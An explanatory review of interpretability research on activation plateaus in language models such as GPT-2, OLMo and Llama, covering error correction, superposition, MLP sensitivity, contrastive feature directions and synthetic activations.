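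A threshold is a simple form of error correction. Suppose a layer discards every feature reading below 0.5 and sets larger ones to 1. As the layer's input moves gradually from one prompt to another, the first prompt's features fade from 1 to 0 while the second prompt's grow from 0 to 1. The layer's output stays the same until the halfway point, then switches all at once. A random perturbation spreads over thousands of features and moves each one only a little, so it has to be large before any reading crosses the threshold.

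### Real and random activations in GPT-2 small

To test for plateaus, Heimersheim ran ten-token passages of web text through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, and took the last token's activation after the first layer. Heimersheim then rotated this vector in random directions, keeping its length fixed, and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For comparison, Heimersheim did the same with random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations.

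When the rotation started from a real activation, the probabilities barely changed until it reached about 40 degrees, but they began to change almost immediately when it started from a random vector.

KL divergence exaggerates how flat the plateaus are. The LASR Labs team, including Mangat, found this in a companion paper on GPT-2 small, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024). (An SAE, or sparse autoencoder, is a small network trained to break activations down into features.) They got a step-shaped KL curve even when they changed the activation just before the unembedding, where no layers remain to correct the change. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of small changes in the logits, so some of the flatness at the start of the curve comes from the measure itself. With L2 distance, which the stable-regions paper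 uses, the change in output rose linearly before the jump, at varying slopes, so the "plateaus" sloped gently upward.

When Heimersheim perturbed the 12th layer instead of the second, the gap between real and random activations disappeared. This suggests that the layers in between produce the gap, and the choice of measure is unlikely to explain it.

Giglemiani and colleagues also moved from one real activation to another in 100 equal steps. The steepest change came at step 52 on average, and usually between steps 30 and 70. They suggest that the model treats the second activation as noise until it makes up about 30% of the mixture, roughly as a threshold would.

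In *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in another of the July results. Heimersheim had reported that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving towards a random one, as if real activations pointed along features. But both kinds of direction included subtracting the original activation. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, real and random directions had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim then added a note to the July report expressing less confidence in that result.

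### Stability without superposition

Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the theory paper, objected in a comment that the GPT-2 results would follow from two simpler facts, that the model predicts well on ordinary text and that it stores and reads information along certain directions.

Chan's example is a test question preceded by different sets of five worked examples. Each set produces a slightly different activation, but the right answer is the same, so the output of a model that answers correctly can't change much between sets. There is no comparable reason for the output to be stable around a random vector, which is far from the activations that ordinary text produces. Random perturbations are also nearly perpendicular to any particular reading direction, so they hardly change the activation's component along it. None of this requires a model to have more features than dimensions. Chan regarded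 the results mainly as a check that the measuring technique works.

Heimersheim agreed that the experiment can't distinguish superposition from its absence, but replied that correct behaviour doesn't explain how the model stays insensitive to perturbations. Something in the layers has to keep them from growing. Heimersheim concluded that explaining the results still requires some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind in the theory of superposition. It could be as simple as neurons that respond only once their input passes a threshold.

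The two positions are compatible, since Chan gives a reason for training to produce plateaus and Heimersheim asks about the mechanism. Chan's argument fits the sharpening that Janiak and colleagues saw during training, because a model that predicts better should be more stable around ordinary text. Sharpening is therefore weak evidence for superposition. But Chan's argument directly covers only differences as small as those between similar prompts. It's less clear why stability should extend to 40 degrees, or why the output should then change so abruptly.

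### Layers and MLPs in GPT-2 Large

In October 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the mechanism that produces the boundaries in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They interpolated between the activation vectors of prompts such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", following an arc to avoid unusually short vectors in the middle.

They first recorded the activation after every later layer instead of only at the end. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and narrowed the boundary between them. Next they measured only at the last layer but patched at different depths, and the boundary was sharper the earlier they patched. Both tests changed which layers the activation crossed as well as how many, so they also kept the number fixed and varied the starting point. Crossing more layers gave a sharper boundary, and early layers had a stronger effect than late ones. Many layers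 together seem to produce the boundary.

To separate the effects of attention and the MLPs, the researchers froze one at a time. At each layer they replaced the attention output with its average over the whole walk, so it no longer varied along the walk. The curves changed little. When they froze the MLP outputs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared.

Attention could in principle produce plateaus too. It uses a function called softmax to turn scores for the earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1. As one score overtakes the rest, its weight switches from nearly 0 to nearly 1. In a later comment, Shinkle described artificial activations that give plateau-like attention outputs for this reason, but added that attention wasn't responsible for the plateaus they had found in real models. Finlayson and colleagues also attribute error correction mainly to the MLPs, based partly on their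 own observations of newer models.

Another candidate was LayerNorm, which rescales each vector before an MLP or attention block uses it. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the walk in a version of the model without LayerNorm and got almost the same curves, with slightly less sharp plateaus. The developers of that version had removed LayerNorm from a trained model and then trained the model further, so other parts may have taken over LayerNorm's role. A model can therefore have plateaus without LayerNorm, but LayerNorm may still contribute to them in an ordinary model.

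### How small effects multiply

The researchers then measured how strongly each MLP's output responds to a small change in its input. This sensitivity peaked around the boundary in successive layers. Neurons also switched on or off more often per unit of distance moved there, so polytope boundaries seem to be denser between plateaus.

A moderate peak in each layer is enough to produce a sharp boundary because the effects multiply. If one layer moves two nearby points 1.1 times as far apart and the next layer does the same, they end up 1.21 times as far apart. Over n layers the total stretch is

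g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ

where each g is one layer's stretch at the place the points have reached. Near the boundary g is above 1, and on the plateaus it is below 1 relative to the walk as a whole. A factor of 0.9 repeated 31 times leaves about 4% of the original separation, which on a graph would look almost flat.

This matters when comparing small and large models. The table's values for the stretch per layer are invented, but its layer counts match the number of layers the inserted activation passes through in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B.

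| Stretch per layer at the boundary | After 15 layers | After 31 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 1.10 | 4.2 | 19.2 |

With identical layers, the deeper model's boundary would be more than four times as steep in the bottom row. Going from 1.05 to 1.10 per layer doubles the slope in the shallow model and quadruples it in the deep one, so the same increase in every layer would make training appear to have a much stronger effect in OLMo-7B.

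One remedy is to compare the stretch per layer by taking the fifteenth root of one slope and the thirty-first root of the other. The correction would be rough because early layers sharpen more than late ones and a grid of 50 points limits the measured slope. It would still be better than the raw slope for testing whether larger models process activations differently.

The experiments on GPT-2 Large show that the sharpening happens in the MLPs, but they don't show why the MLPs' sensitivity peaks where it does. A threshold on each feature would produce such peaks, but other kinds of learned nonlinearity might too.

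### Are feature directions special?

If plateaus result from error correction for superposition, the model should suppress perturbations in arbitrary directions but still respond to real features, because otherwise it would erase the signal along with the noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction, which is more specific than the existence of plateaus, in June 2026.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the researchers built candidates from matched prompts. For gender, they averaged the difference between the activations for sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these contrastive directions, with 14 for concepts such as tense and wealth, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. They then rotated activations towards each of two directions and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded where the output crossed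 a threshold.

After rescaling so that each direction alone reaches the threshold at a distance of 1, they fitted the crossing points to the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

where x and y are the amounts of the two directions in the perturbation. If p is 2, the curve is a circle, and a mixture crosses the threshold at the same distance as either pure direction. If p is larger, the curve bulges outwards, and a mixture has to go further. As p grows without limit the curve approaches a square, as if each direction had its own independent threshold.

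The mean p for 318 pairs of contrastive directions was 2.42 (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 2.62). The mean was 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for a stricter control, which used averaged differences between real activations with no shared concept. The contrastive result held in all six models and when the researchers changed the layer, the threshold or the measure of output change.

The effect is consistent but modest. By the formula, an even mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a pure direction, which is about 6% further at p = 2.42, compared with 41% for fully independent thresholds. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true p is higher, because contrastive directions only approximately match the model's features. They checked this in a small artificial network with known features. The true directions gave a p between 3 and 3.4, and tilting them until their cosine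 similarity with the features was about 0.8 reduced p to between 2.3 and 2.6.

They also argue that p must exceed 2 for a model to favour more directions than it has dimensions. With p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic form, whose surfaces of equal response are ellipsoids. An ellipsoid has no more principal axes than the space has dimensions, so it can't single out tens of thousands of features.

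But a p above 2 doesn't establish that there are so many features. Thirty-three directions fit easily into a space with thousands of dimensions, and a model without superposition could have a separate threshold for each of them. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest p also turned up some that didn't otherwise behave like features. The result does show that these models respond differently to some meaningful directions than to mixtures of them, which goes beyond the plateaus Chan was discussing.

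Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer two other interpretations of the plateaus. The first is that training may have made the model robust around the activations that usually occur, without any mechanism for cleaning up interference. The second is that those activations may lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and later layers may push small deviations back towards it. This would also be a form of correction, but it doesn't require features with fixed directions. They note that their result about p holds whichever interpretation is right.

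### Activations that no prompt produces

Heimersheim has also raised a problem for all of these experiments. If an activation is a sum of a small number of features, real activations occupy only a spiky part of the space. In a toy model with eight features in three dimensions and two features active at a time, they all lie on a set of intersecting planes. Halfway between two activations with 100 different features each, the vector contains 200 features at half strength, which may be unlike anything that a prompt produces. Heimersheim concluded that the stable-region experiments should be far outside the model's normal range, and found their results more confusing for that reason.

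The worry affects boundaries more than plateaus. Each walk begins at an activation from a real prompt, and training on ordinary text encourages stability nearby. The boundary usually lies near the middle of the walk, among activations that may never have occurred in training. Because every relative curve has to rise from 0 to 1, a steep middle could be a by-product of stability at the ends. In that case, sharper boundaries wouldn't show that the model had learned to separate two meanings.

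Researchers can also use synthetic activations to find out what plateaus depend on. Giglemiani and colleagues built them for GPT-2 small using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a long list. In the simpler version, they replaced each active latent with another that is active about equally often. In the other, they also tried to preserve the angles between the strongest latent and the others.

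The elaborate activations behaved much like real ones as destinations. When the team moved a real activation towards them, the steepest change came at step 43 on average, compared with 41 for real destinations and 52 for random ones. They did worse as starting points. The output moved away sooner than it did from a real activation, and the plateaus around them looked similar to those around random vectors. The simpler version did even worse.

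So a plausible collection of latents isn't enough to put an activation on a proper plateau. Either the latents aren't the features that the model computes with, or real features occur in combinations that the construction didn't reproduce. The result is some evidence against a simple threshold on each latent, but it doesn't directly test the July proposal, because Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus after adding or removing a couple of latents, and the team replaced all the active ones.

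Finlayson and colleagues found a related difference between natural and synthetic activations in finished Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models. They moved around a circle through two activations and measured how fast the output changed. In natural pairs, each activation had its own zone where the output changed slowly, with a fast zone between them. Synthetic pairs with similar statistics mostly shared one slow zone. The height of the barrier between the two activations separated natural from synthetic pairs with scores between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

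Their synthetic activations did have slow zones, which fits poorly with the immediate change Heimersheim saw from random vectors in GPT-2 small. Differences between the experiments, including the models and the number of layers crossed, might explain this. Both experiments support the main point that models respond differently around real activations than around synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance. Finlayson and colleagues also found that synthetic activations tended to shrink in the next layers while real ones grew, and that this difference faded as the synthetic ones passed through more layers. They interpret this as the model gradually moving unfamiliar activations towards familiar ones.

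### Finished models

These later plateau experiments all used fully trained models, and none compared models of different sizes within a family. Only Janiak and colleagues tested how the boundaries change with training or size.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, did use training checkpoints, but to study a different kind of correction. They found that a layer often partly reverses what the previous layer added to the residual stream. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of this 5% of the way through training. The effect began to appear by 21%, after roughly half a trillion tokens, and then strengthened.

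Plateaus can't depend on this reversal in general, because Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it in GPT-2, which does have plateaus. The reversal may therefore be unrelated to the sharpening of boundaries in OLMo. Repeating Shinkle and Heimersheim's freezing experiment at several OLMo checkpoints, and measuring the stretch in each layer, would test the cause of the sharpening more directly. If training sharpens boundaries through the MLPs, the MLPs' sensitivity peaks should grow from one checkpoint to the next, and freezing the MLPs should remove the sharpening as well as the plateaus.
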